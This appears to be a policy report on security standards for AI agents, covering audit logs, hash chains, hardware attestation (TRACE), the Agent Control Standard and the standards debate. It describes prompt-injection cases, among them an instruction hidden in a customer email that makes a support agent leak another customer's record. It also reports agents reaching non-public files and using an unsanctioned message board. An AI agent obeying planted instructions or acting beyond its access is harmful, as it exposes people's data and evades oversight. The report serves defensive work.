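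There is little evidence yet on which combination works best. Michael and Roesner's survey compares designs without testing them against each other, but Roesner and other researchers have built Janus, a framework for comparing kinds of permission on security and ease of use. The most useful comparison would have people use each approach for the same tasks, with the agent facing the same attacks, and count how many harmful actions went ahead, how many legitimate tasks failed and how often the agent interrupted its user.

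## Audit: what record can prove what an agent did

Suppose the support agent has sent one customer's record to a stranger. The shop has to find out whether a planted instruction, an overly broad permission or a mistake caused the leak. It may also have to prove its answer to the customer, an insurer or a court. Most software logs don't contain enough information for that.

### What an ordinary log leaves out

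The shop's log of the leak might look like this:

```
09:14:02  support-svc  mail  read  message=118   ok
09:14:05  support-svc  db    open  customer=2093 ok
09:14:09  support-svc  mail  send  message=640   ok
```

Customer 4471 wrote message 118 and hid an instruction in it to fetch someone else's record. The log would look the same if customer 2093 had written from a second email address and received their own order history, so an investigator needs a fuller record to tell the two cases apart.

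| Question | What a useful record holds | What the shop's log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | An identity that only this agent uses, with the versions of its model and harness | An account name that other programs may share |
| On whose authority? | The person whose task it was, and the permissions in force at that moment | Nothing |
| Which tool, with what inputs? | The whole tool call, including the recipient and text of an email | The tool and a message number |
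| What had the agent read? | Each document or message, its source and when it arrived | That the agent opened message 118, without the text |
| What resulted? | The tool's output and any change it made | "ok", meaning that the operation ran |
| Who approved it? | The rule or person that allowed the action, and the version of the policy | Nothing |

In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, Goli (2026), an AI engineer at Capital One, asks for much the same evidence. Goli adds that a policy layer should make and record each authorisation decision, so that investigators don't have to rely on the model's own reasoning. The record also has to show the agent's permissions at the time of the incident, because a least-privilege policy doesn't prove that the agent had least privilege that day.

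*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a hypothetical coding agent. A developer asks the agent to summarise issues on GitHub, and one issue contains hidden instructions to read a file of passwords and send it away. The theft goes unnoticed for days because every logged tool call looks normal. The log contains the file access and the outgoing web request, but no entry links the two.

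Goli also wants the record to show whether each input influenced a decision. That is probably too much to require, because it is hard to trace a model's answer to particular inputs. A standard could more realistically require a list of everything the agent had read before it acted.

### How a hash chain exposes edits

Someone who can edit the log can hide the leak. If an employee changed 2093 to 4471 in the second line, the agent would appear to have opened the sender's own record.

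A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint and always produces the same fingerprint for the same text. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the previous fingerprint:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the log's i-th entry and h_i is its fingerprint. SHA-256 fingerprints are 64 characters long, so this example uses a toy function that a reader can check by hand. H(h, e) is the last three digits of 7h + 13e, and the chain starts from h_0 = 1. The number in each log line stands for the whole entry. For the second entry, 7 × 541 + 13 × 2093 = 30,996, so the fingerprint is 996.

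| Entry | Original number | Original fingerprint | Edited number | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read message | 118 | 541 | 118 | 541 |
| 2. Open record | 2093 | 996 | 4471 | 910 |
| 3. Send message | 640 | 292 | 640 | 690 |

If the employee edits only the number, the stored fingerprint, 996, will no longer match the entry, and anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. But if the employee also replaces the last two fingerprints with 910 and 690, the altered log will be consistent.

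The chain therefore needs an anchor, a copy of a recent fingerprint kept where the employee can't change it. If the shop had sent 292 to an outside register at 09:15, the edited log's final fingerprint, 690, would not match it. The employee can still rewrite anything logged since the last anchor, so a shop that anchors its log once an hour could lose up to an hour of reliable evidence.

(The toy function would be useless in practice, because a forger could find an entry with a matching fingerprint within a thousand tries. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible fingerprints.)

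### What the chain cannot show

A hash chain protects only what the harness logged. If the agent sent a second email and the harness never logged it, the three-entry chain would still pass every check. The shop might find the missing email by comparing the log with the mail server's records, provided the agent can't alter those either.

A chain also can't reveal that an entry was false when it was written. If a compromised mail tool reported sending a message to customer 2093 but sent it elsewhere, the log would contain the false address and the fingerprints would still match.

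The chain also doesn't show why the model acted. Message 118 came before the database query, but that doesn't prove it caused the query. Some log formats include the model's written reasoning, which may help but can't settle the question. If the shop has saved the full input, it can test this better by giving the same model that input several times with the suspicious sentence and several times without it. If the model requests record 2093 only when the sentence is there, the sentence very probably caused the leak.

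Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would give agent logs a common format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes records with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a trust level. A SHA-256 hash chain links the records, and digital signatures are optional. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed record of messages, tool calls, reasoning traces and system events. Both are drafts, not IETF standards.

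### TRACE: evidence from the hardware

An outsider who receives the shop's log has to trust the software that produced it. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) tries to reduce the need for that trust by using evidence from the processor. The company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026), which announced the contribution on 25 August. The foundation provides neutral governance, and the Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work.

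TRACE relies on attestation, in which a chip vouches for the software it is running. The process is roughly as follows:

1. The operator starts the agent's software in a protected virtual machine. The chip encrypts the machine's memory, so even the cloud company that owns the computer can't read it.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the software, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the operator can't extract.
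3. The system produces a signed record that ties this measurement to the agent's identity, model, policy and tool use.
4. A verifier compares the measurement with the expected value and adds its verdict. A public, append-only register holds an anchor for the record.

*TRACE v0.1* supports chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and includes a sample record for a payments agent. The record names the agent and the model, classes the data as confidential, and contains hashes of the model's weights and of the policy, which is in "enforce" mode. It covers tool use only with a hash of the transcript and a count of three calls.

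Such a record could help show that the support agent's approved harness was running with the shop's policy switched on. It couldn't show by itself that an email went to the wrong person. To prove that, the shop would have to keep the full transcript, which an auditor could check against the hash. The transcript would also have to record who set the task or approved a payment, because the sample has no field for that.

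*Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports OPAQUE's argument for TRACE, which is that "documented policies and sandbox configurations" don't prove which controls stayed in force. That is a fair criticism of ordinary audits, which often rely on an operator's own description of its settings. But OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, goes further and says that with general adoption "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did." The hardware evidence can establish only which software produced a record, and the record will still pass verification if that software has a bug or omits an event.

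Attestation is also limited by when it happens. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation at launch as well established, but says continuous attestation at runtime "remains largely undefined." An attacker who took over the harness an hour after launch might not change the launch measurement. And if a shop uses a model on a supplier's servers, the shop's own chip can't measure those servers.

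TRACE is still a developer preview, and its maintainers warn that later versions may be incompatible. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE reference library in ten weeks. The downloads suggest interest, but automated systems can download the same package repeatedly, so the count doesn't measure how many companies use TRACE in production.

### The Agent Control Standard: a decision and an entry for each step

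The Agent Control Standard (ACS) became public in May 2026, and in September the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that ACS had been donated to it. OWASP is an open community best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) says that other standards describe how agents communicate and how they fail, but that none had described how a defender intervenes. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor to ACS and sells such defences.

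ACS uses hooks, which are points where the harness pauses and consults a separate program, the Guardian Agent. At the shop, a hook would work like this:

1. Before the harness opens record 2093, it sends the Guardian the proposed tool call and its inputs.
2. The Guardian can allow the call, deny it, modify it, ask about it or defer it. Under the shop's policy it denies the call, because customer 4471 sent the email.
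3. The harness obeys the decision, and the step becomes an entry in the session's SHA-256 chain.

The draft text of version 0.1.0 of the *Agent Control Standard* separates a compulsory core from optional profiles. The core requires hooks for the start and end of a session, the message or event that triggers the agent, each tool request and result, and the agent's response. It also requires all five decisions, the hash chain, and protection against someone resending an old request. The profiles add more evidence:

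| Optional profile | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Trace | Events in formats that security monitoring tools already read |
| Inspect | An inventory of the agent's models, tools, data sources and memory |
| Provenance | The origin of individual pieces of data |
| Crypto | Digital signatures, including types designed to resist quantum computers |
| Audit | A hash of each request's content in the chain |

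The last row matters because, in the core alone, the chain has to cover only information about each step, such as its type, and can leave out the content of the request. A shop could therefore comply with ACS and still keep a log in which someone could change an email's recipient without breaking the chain. The core also doesn't require a record of where the agent's input came from, which the shop would need to identify message 118 as the cause. A buyer who wants useful evidence should ask for the Audit and Provenance profiles by name.

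There is little evidence of adoption. Fogel reports that Pillar is adopting ACS across its own platform. The launch release, reproduced in 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, names a co-founder of Zenity, another security company, as a co-creator. Neither source gives the number of agents using ACS. A public copy of the project's *Agent Control Standard* roadmap leaves a sample Guardian and sample connections to MCP for later versions.

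### Whether the two can work together

TRACE and ACS do different jobs, so a company could reasonably want both.

| | TRACE v0.1 | ACS v0.1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Show which software and policy were running | Decide on an agent's actions and log them |
| Evidence of tool calls | A hash and a count | An entry for each request and result |
| Special hardware | Yes | No |
| Main backers | OPAQUE, AMD, Intel, Microsoft, TII and the Linux Foundation | OWASP, with contributors including Pillar and Zenity |
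| Reported use | Nearly 135,000 downloads | Pillar's own platform |

The shop could run its harness and Guardian inside a protected virtual machine. It would put the hash of the Guardian's rules in TRACE's policy field and the hash of the ACS log in TRACE's transcript field. An auditor could then check both that the approved Guardian was running and what it had decided.

Nobody has yet specified this combination, and neither specification lists the other among the standards it builds on. TRACE's reference implementation also enforces policies on MCP tool calls, which overlaps with the Guardian's job. Both specifications can use the CycloneDX inventory format, but TRACE names version 1.7 and ACS names version 1.6.

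The name "ACS" may also cause confusion, because Microsoft, which backs TRACE, has published a separate Agent Control Specification with the same abbreviation. A supplier that claims to support "ACS" should say which one it means.

### No benchmark tests the record

Buyers can compare agents by how often attacks succeed, but they have no comparable way to learn whether the logs would help after an attack. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, including ten benchmarks. They checked the benchmarks against eight measures of how well a system is run, such as these:

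- Audit breadth, meaning how completely the log covers what happened, appeared in none of the ten.
- Recovery time after a compromise appeared in none.
- None checked whether actions and memory entries carried a verifiable source.
- None tested how quickly an operator could withdraw an agent's permissions.

Six of the eight measures had no coverage. The defences did a little better, with four of the 12 that Chen and colleagues examined addressing auditability, most of them only partly. FIDES partly addressed it, and CaMeL didn't address it.

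Chen and colleagues devised the eight measures themselves, and most of the benchmarks were designed to study attacks, so a low score doesn't mean a benchmark failed at its own purpose. One person classified the papers, with no second reviewer to check the judgements, and the search ended in March 2026. Still, a count of zero out of ten makes the overall result hard to dispute.

Part of the reason is that a benchmark can't score a log as 80% complete until someone has defined a complete log. Testers could avoid this problem by staging incidents and giving investigators only the records. The investigators might have to identify the agent, the cause and the affected customers in 50 apparent leaks, while the testers count the correct answers and the hours each one took. Some of the 50 should be harmless events that resemble leaks, since a log that makes everything look suspicious isn't much use.

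### Complete logs against privacy, cost and secrecy

A log with enough detail to answer all six questions contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. It is effectively a second copy of the shop's most sensitive data, and a thief who can't reach the database may try the log. Erasing a customer's data on request is also a problem, because deleting an entry breaks the chain.

The usual solution is to put only a hash of the personal data in the chain and keep the data elsewhere. The shop can then delete the email and leave the chain intact. But a plain hash of something short is easy to reverse. Anyone who suspects that an entry refers to a particular email address can hash that address and compare the results. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, as long as the shop keeps the number secret and deletes it along with the data. After the deletion, the chain still proves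 that a message existed, but no one can use it any longer to establish what the message contained. The shop therefore has to keep the text long enough for a leak to be discovered, within the limit set by privacy law.

The storage a log needs depends heavily on how the harness writes it. Each input repeats the whole conversation so far, so saving every input in full stores the early material repeatedly. If a coding agent makes 500 tool calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, saving every input would take about 250 million tokens, or roughly a gigabyte of text, for one task. An investigator could still rebuild every input from a log that saves each addition once, which would take a million tokens, or about 4 megabytes.

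Reading logs costs more than storing them, so there is good reason to require more logging from some agents than others. Goli suggests that an agent that summarises public documents needs less telemetry than one that can move money or send messages outside the company. The shop might keep full records for refunds and order queries, and a short log for general questions. The risk is that an agent the shop has classed as harmless turns out to have more access than anyone realised, leaving the shop without a detailed record if something goes wrong.

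Companies also have commercial reasons to keep logs private. The shop's instructions and fraud rules appear in the agent's input, and a model supplier may not want to release its model's reasoning. With TRACE's hashes, the shop could show an insurer that a particular policy was in force without sending the policy. But the insurer wouldn't learn whether the policy was good, because a refund limit of £20 and one of £20,000 both produce valid hashes. An independent auditor could read the policy in confidence and assess it, at extra cost.

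### When one chain of actions crosses several companies

Suppose the shop's agent asks the parcel company's agent to redirect a delivery, that agent passes the request to a local courier, and the parcel goes to a thief. Each company's log may be complete and correct, but no single log covers the whole sequence of events. The courier's log shows a valid order from the parcel company, while the email that led to the request is in the shop's log.

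Recent incidents suggest that such evidence can take a long time to assemble. Goli recounts that the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents four days later. An OpenAI agent also gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but Services Australia, the agency responsible, received no notice until 10 September, 84 days later. By contrast, when the UK AI Security Institute's own monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, its team contained the incident within an hour.

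Even inside one company, one agent's record may explain little. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which Goli cites, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board during the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. An investigator would have to trace instructions from one agent's output to another agent's input hundreds of times.

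ACS aims for this kind of tracing. Its roadmap defines a traceable agent as one whose actions people can follow back to the original task, even through several agents and software systems. However, the core's hash chain covers only one session, so the shop and the parcel company would probably each have a separate chain. To link the chains, the companies would need at least to pass along a common task number and log a hash of every message they exchange. If the shop logs the hash of a request it sends, and the parcel company logs the same hash when it receives the request, neither can later alter the request without creating a mismatch with the other's log.

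Matching hashes don't help if one company refuses to open its log. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA don't require the company to share it, and neither would a common file format. The shop would have to agree on access in advance. Its contract with the parcel company could require each side to keep records of shared tasks for a fixed period and hand over the relevant entries within, for example, two days of a suspected incident. The shop has no contract with the courier, so the parcel company would have to impose the same terms on the courier.

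## Why no common architecture exists, and whether to set one now

The shop and the parcel company can agree by contract on what to log and when to share it, but every other pair of companies would have to negotiate its own terms. A common architecture could settle these terms once, but none of the standards bodies described earlier has finished one. Five explanations are common: nobody agrees what an agent is, the designs are still changing, each body has a different threat in mind, standards take a long time to develop, and too many organisations are involved. Some of these explanations have better evidence than others.

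### The meaning of "agent"

Anthropic (2026), which sells agents, wrote in its response to NIST that the term "agent" has no rigorous, settled definition. Its own products include a chat assistant that runs code, an agent that browses the web and groups of agents that work in parallel. The boundary between agents and chatbots is also blurred. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a pure chatbot as having no tools. It adds that a chatbot that searches the web is potentially an agent.

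This explanation is weak because most descriptions share the same core of a model and a harness. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA closely followed the wording NIST had used in January. A standard can also set its own scope, as NIST did when it limited its request to agents that make persistent changes outside themselves. The support agent counts as an agent under all these descriptions, yet the shop still has no finished standard to follow.

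The lack of an agreed meaning for "secure" causes more trouble. In their July 2026 research agenda, *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues write that without standards, organisations "have no common basis for determining what 'secure' means for an agentic system". Anthropic also sees no shared baseline for "secure enough" when someone connects an agent to their accounts, tools and data. But Gekker and colleagues present the lack of a definition as a result of the lack of standards, so it can't fully explain why there are no standards.

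### Layers that keep changing

Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, its tools, the harness and the environment it runs in. TechNet (2026), a network of technology company executives, uses three, combining the tools and the harness. The names of the layers are therefore fairly stable, but which layer does what changes. Anthropic reports that many safeguards start in the harness or product, and that developers train them into the model once they prove useful. For example, a classifier, the model's training or a label on the tool could each make an agent pause before deleting a database. A standard that assigned this job to one layer might not fit the next version of the product.

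The interfaces between agents are even less settled. Anthropic asks whether, when one agent delegates a task to a second and the second calls a third, the third should receive the first one's credentials. It expects the answer to vary between designs. Hayum and colleagues point out that Google's A2A protocol secures the channel between two agents but doesn't identify either agent's developer or model to the other.

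MCP gave agents and tools a common interface while the products on both sides were changing quickly, so a standard doesn't always have to wait for products to stabilize. Instability is a good reason to delay detailed rules on delegation between agents, but it doesn't justify leaving ordinary tool calls without any rules.

### Different threat models

Differences in threat models are the best-documented reason no common architecture exists, because they appear in the published scopes. Anthropic reviewed NIST's documents and found that none covers an agent that causes harm within its permissions when nobody has attacked or misused it.

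| NIST document | Subject | What it leaves out, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 | Attacks on machine learning | Failures caused by design flaws |
| AI 800-1 | Deliberate misuse of models | Accidental harm to the public |
| AI 600-1 | Risks of generative AI | Misaligned goals, which the first draft included |
| SP 800-218A | Secure development | Deployment and operation |
| SP 800-61 | Incident response | Harm by a system with valid access; all seven examples involve an attacker |

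Anthropic considers each of these choices reasonable on its own. It illustrates the resulting gap with an agent that is barred from the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent was allowed to read all of these sources, so it would pass a test of file permissions, but the employer would probably still think something had gone wrong.

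Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026), writing for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security research institute, found related gaps. They write that SP 800-160, NIST's guide to engineering secure systems, assumes software does exactly what its programmers specified, and that SP 800-53 assumes a log can attribute each action to a specific actor, which is hard when agents create other agents. Anthropic and FDD want quite different things from the government, so their agreement that there are gaps is more convincing than either filing alone.

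NIST has since filled part of the gap by defining a control incident, but its November taxonomy still covers only attacks. Standards bodies with different threat models can still agree on some components. For example, a good record of tool calls would help investigators whether an attacker or the agent itself caused the harm. Agreeing on a test is harder, because whoever writes it has to decide which harms count as failures.

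### Slow standards and NIST's listening session

The complaint about speed was prominent when NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. In CSO Online's *US dominance of agentic AI at the heart of new NIST initiative* (2026), Gary Phipps of Helmet Security described it as one "whose first concrete deliverable is a listening session in April". Phipps added that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework took roughly two years, during which generative AI grew from almost nothing into a major concern for security teams. Helmet sells security for agents, so it benefits if customers don't wait for NIST.

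The criticism was fair at the time, when NIST was mainly collecting opinions. NIST has since published the summary of responses in AI 800-5, the October practices and the draft taxonomy. Johnson reports that the practices are the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in model tests. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the identity project has also published a summary of its comments and an online resource hub. The project now takes feedback at any time instead of in fixed comment periods, which should save some time. This is a lot of work for nine months, but all of it is voluntary, and none of it specifies what a supplier's agent must do to count as secure.

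MCP spread much faster than IEEE is developing its agent standards. Anthropic released MCP in late 2024, it was widely adopted within months, and Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation about a year after releasing it. Some of IEEE's agent projects have until December 2029, and even the earliest are little more than a year old, so a finished standard by now would have been surprising.

Slow procedures explain the lack of a formal standard, but not why companies haven't agreed on an informal security architecture as quickly as they adopted MCP. Incentives may be part of the reason. Anthropic writes that the market currently rewards companies for shipping fast and connecting to many services. MCP helps them do that, while a security architecture mostly prevents losses that may never happen.

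### Many organisations

Several bodies are working on agent identity at once, and in February Booth and colleagues were still asking which standards existed. TechNet warns that incompatible identity schemes would raise costs and complicate incident response. But there is little evidence that dividing the work caused the gap. None of these bodies has announced a sandboxing standard, for example, so rivalry between them can hardly be delaying one.

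The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market advocacy group, argues that fear of antitrust enforcement may discourage competitors from working together on security. US authorities withdrew their guidelines on such collaboration in December 2024 and began an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. CEI doesn't name a project that companies abandoned for this reason, and AMD, Intel and Microsoft still developed TRACE together.

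National rivalry could also make a worldwide architecture harder to achieve. NIST described its initiative as a way of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", and Anthropic wants the major agent standards to remain under American stewardship. China's standards committee is writing its own guidelines. The rivalry might lead to two competing architectures, but it doesn't explain why neither country has a complete one yet.

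Of the proposed causes for the lack of a common architecture, conflicting threat models have the best evidence, followed by slow procedures and unstable interfaces. The claims that the definition of "agent" and the number of organisations contribute are mostly assertion.

### The case for flexible guidance

Anthropic says the unsettled definition of an agent is in some ways a healthy sign, because developers are still trying many designs. It worries that detailed rules would lock in one design before anyone knows which works best.

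Its best evidence is about how people supervise Claude Code. Anthropic found that experienced users let actions go ahead automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in. An early rule that required approval for every action would have imposed a method that these users were abandoning. But the data come from one company's product and don't show that the experienced users' method is safer.

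TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) want the government to specify results and let companies choose how to achieve them. TechNet suggests baseline objectives such as preventing unauthorised tool calls, enforcing least privilege, keeping actions auditable and allowing rollback. Both groups cite aviation, where US regulators have replaced some uniform requirements with rules based on performance and risk. CCIA adds that the government should check whether existing laws cover a problem before passing new ones. Both groups represent companies that develop agents and would have to pay to comply with stricter rules.

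In its filing, CEI calls for legal protection for companies that share security information and for "regulatory sandboxes", but it doesn't ask NIST to delay security standards. Regulatory sandboxes are supervised trials of new products, unrelated to the software sandboxes described earlier.

The main weakness of rules about results is that someone has to measure the results. CCIA says that methods for evaluating agents are at an early stage, and Anthropic says there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving. No one can test compliance with a rule such as "prevent unauthorised tool calls" until someone decides which attacks to try and how many may succeed. Flexible guidance could therefore mean years without an enforceable requirement.

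### The case for minimum requirements now

Siskind and colleagues want NIST to set minimum engineering requirements for an agent's authority to act, the security of its tool calls, changes to the agent, and containment. They would require federal agencies to buy products that comply. They argue that agencies were already deploying agents in early 2026, while NIST's control overlays for agents were still in development.

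They also cite an analysis by the security company Koi, which found that 824 of about 10,700 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent add-ons, were malicious or unauthorised. That is nearly 8%, although the figure doesn't show how many people installed them. Anthropic is less alarmed about the present and thinks most attackers still make more money from phishing and ransomware. It expects this to change as agents gain access to more valuable data, and also wants companies to improve their defences before then.

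Siskind and colleagues recommend starting with the outcomes that must never happen, an approach developed at Idaho National Laboratory. The shop could apply it like this:

1. It chooses an unacceptable outcome, such as the theft of the whole customer database.
2. It lists the routes by which this could happen, including the database tool, the mail server and the logs.
3. It redesigns the system to close each route. For example, the database tool could return only one customer's orders per conversation, whatever the model requests.

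With this approach, the shop doesn't have to predict which attack someone will use or which model it will be running next year. But the paper acknowledges that the approach works only for harms people can define in advance, and so proposes combining it with monitoring and human oversight. The paper's examples mainly concern Russia and China, and its argument is stronger for federal agencies than for a shop selling garden tools.

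The CNAS request is narrower. Hayum and colleagues want an open standard for verifying an agent's basic identity, which they call a "necessary and yet unbuilt" floor. It would let one agent at least judge another by its developer's reputation. They warn that without mature frameworks, adoption will either stall or continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. But they write that "there is no universal configuration", because the right protection depends on factors such as an agent's memory, permissions and monitoring. Their filing supports a minimum standard more than a complete architecture.

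The two sides overlap considerably. TechNet and CCIA also want the government to favour secure products when it buys software, and TechNet's objectives cover much of what FDD wants. They differ mainly on how specific the requirements should be. For the support agent, the options might look like this:

| Type of rule | Possible wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The shop assesses how the agent might leak records | An inspector can hardly ever fail it |
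| Result | No record reaches the wrong address in an agreed set of attacks | Someone has to agree on the attacks |
| Minimum design | Software outside the model checks every outgoing message | The software may enforce a bad policy |
| Full architecture | The harness sends a standard request to a standard policy checker | It may not suit browser agents or later designs |

A minimum design rule is practical now for agents with narrow jobs, because testers can check it with scripted attacks. A full architecture would require settling interfaces that are still changing.

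### What the OSI comparison suggests

Arnaud Taddei told ITU that "now is the good moment to do standardization" and compared the work ahead with the OSI model of network layers. His group would do much of that work. ITU's article describes OSI as the basis of the systems that support today's communication networks, which is only partly true.

International standards bodies published the OSI model in 1984. Its seven layers, from the physical connection up to the application, gave engineers a vocabulary they still use, for example when they call a web filter a "layer 7" device.

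The protocols that committees wrote for those layers were much less successful. ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, switched to the TCP/IP protocols in January 1983. These were simpler, already worked and were widely available, so they spread while vendors were still developing OSI products. The US government began requiring OSI protocols in its network purchases in 1990, but many agencies kept using TCP/IP, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. Some work from the OSI period survived, such as the X.509 certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity.

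Like TCP/IP, MCP is a working protocol that spread before the committees had finished. A complete agent architecture published in 2029 could arrive too late to matter. A common vocabulary and a few reusable parts, such as a format for agent credentials, would be more likely to last. The failed purchasing rule is also a warning for FDD, although requiring a few security properties that many products could have is easier than requiring a particular family of protocols.

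The success of TCP/IP doesn't mean that security can wait. The internet's original email protocol, published in 1982, let senders claim to be anyone. Checks against forged senders took more than two decades to become common, and they are still incomplete. The support agent depends on those checks when it decides which orders a customer may see. If agent protocols develop the same way, companies will spend years adding protections to protocols already in wide use.

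The comparison with OSI is also limited technically, because an OSI layer can rely on a defined service from the layer below, but a language model can't provide an equally dependable one. An architecture for agents would therefore have to get its guarantees from the harness, the identity system and the tools.

### How experts ranked standards against other work

Standards also compete with other security work for money and specialists. Gekker and colleagues tried to compare the options in several steps:

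1. Researchers at RAND and the security company Irregular interviewed five experts and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects.
2. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society attended a workshop, suggested more projects and rated each one's importance from 1 to 5.
3. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take.
4. The researchers searched public sources for existing work on each project.

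They converted the importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission frameworks for agents | 46.0 | 0.03 |
| Risk management framework for agents | 33.1 | 0.84 |
| AI security standards | 32.5 | 0.54 |
| Red-teaming specifications | 18.0 | 1.27 |
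| Standard taxonomy | 15.2 | 0.51 |

Security standards ranked seventh on the published cost-effectiveness list, but eighth by raw score, because the list omits a higher-scoring project on auditing. They missed the top ten for importance. Permission frameworks ranked third for importance but scored very low on cost-effectiveness. By the formula, their combined figure for effort and existing work must be roughly 25 times that of standards. The taxonomy's low importance score also suggests that experts don't regard terminology as the main obstacle.

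The rankings are sensitive to individual opinions. If one of the 14 participants had raised a rating for standards from 4 to 5, the average would have risen by about 6.4 points, enough to put standards in the top ten for importance. The researchers recruited participants mostly through professional networks. Irregular also sells red-teaming and auditing, and the paper discloses that its recommendations on standards could expand the market for those services. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The standards item covers AI systems in general, so its score doesn't show how the participants would have ranked a common architecture for agents.

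The paper's first suggested project on standards is to build a table that maps security objectives, such as isolation, supervision and identity, to components such as models, data, containers and hardware. The table might show that containers need isolation almost everywhere, while duplicate hardware makes sense only for critical infrastructure. Industry groups would then check it against real systems. This work could begin before anyone settles how agents should delegate tasks to each other, and it would show which requirements already apply to most designs.
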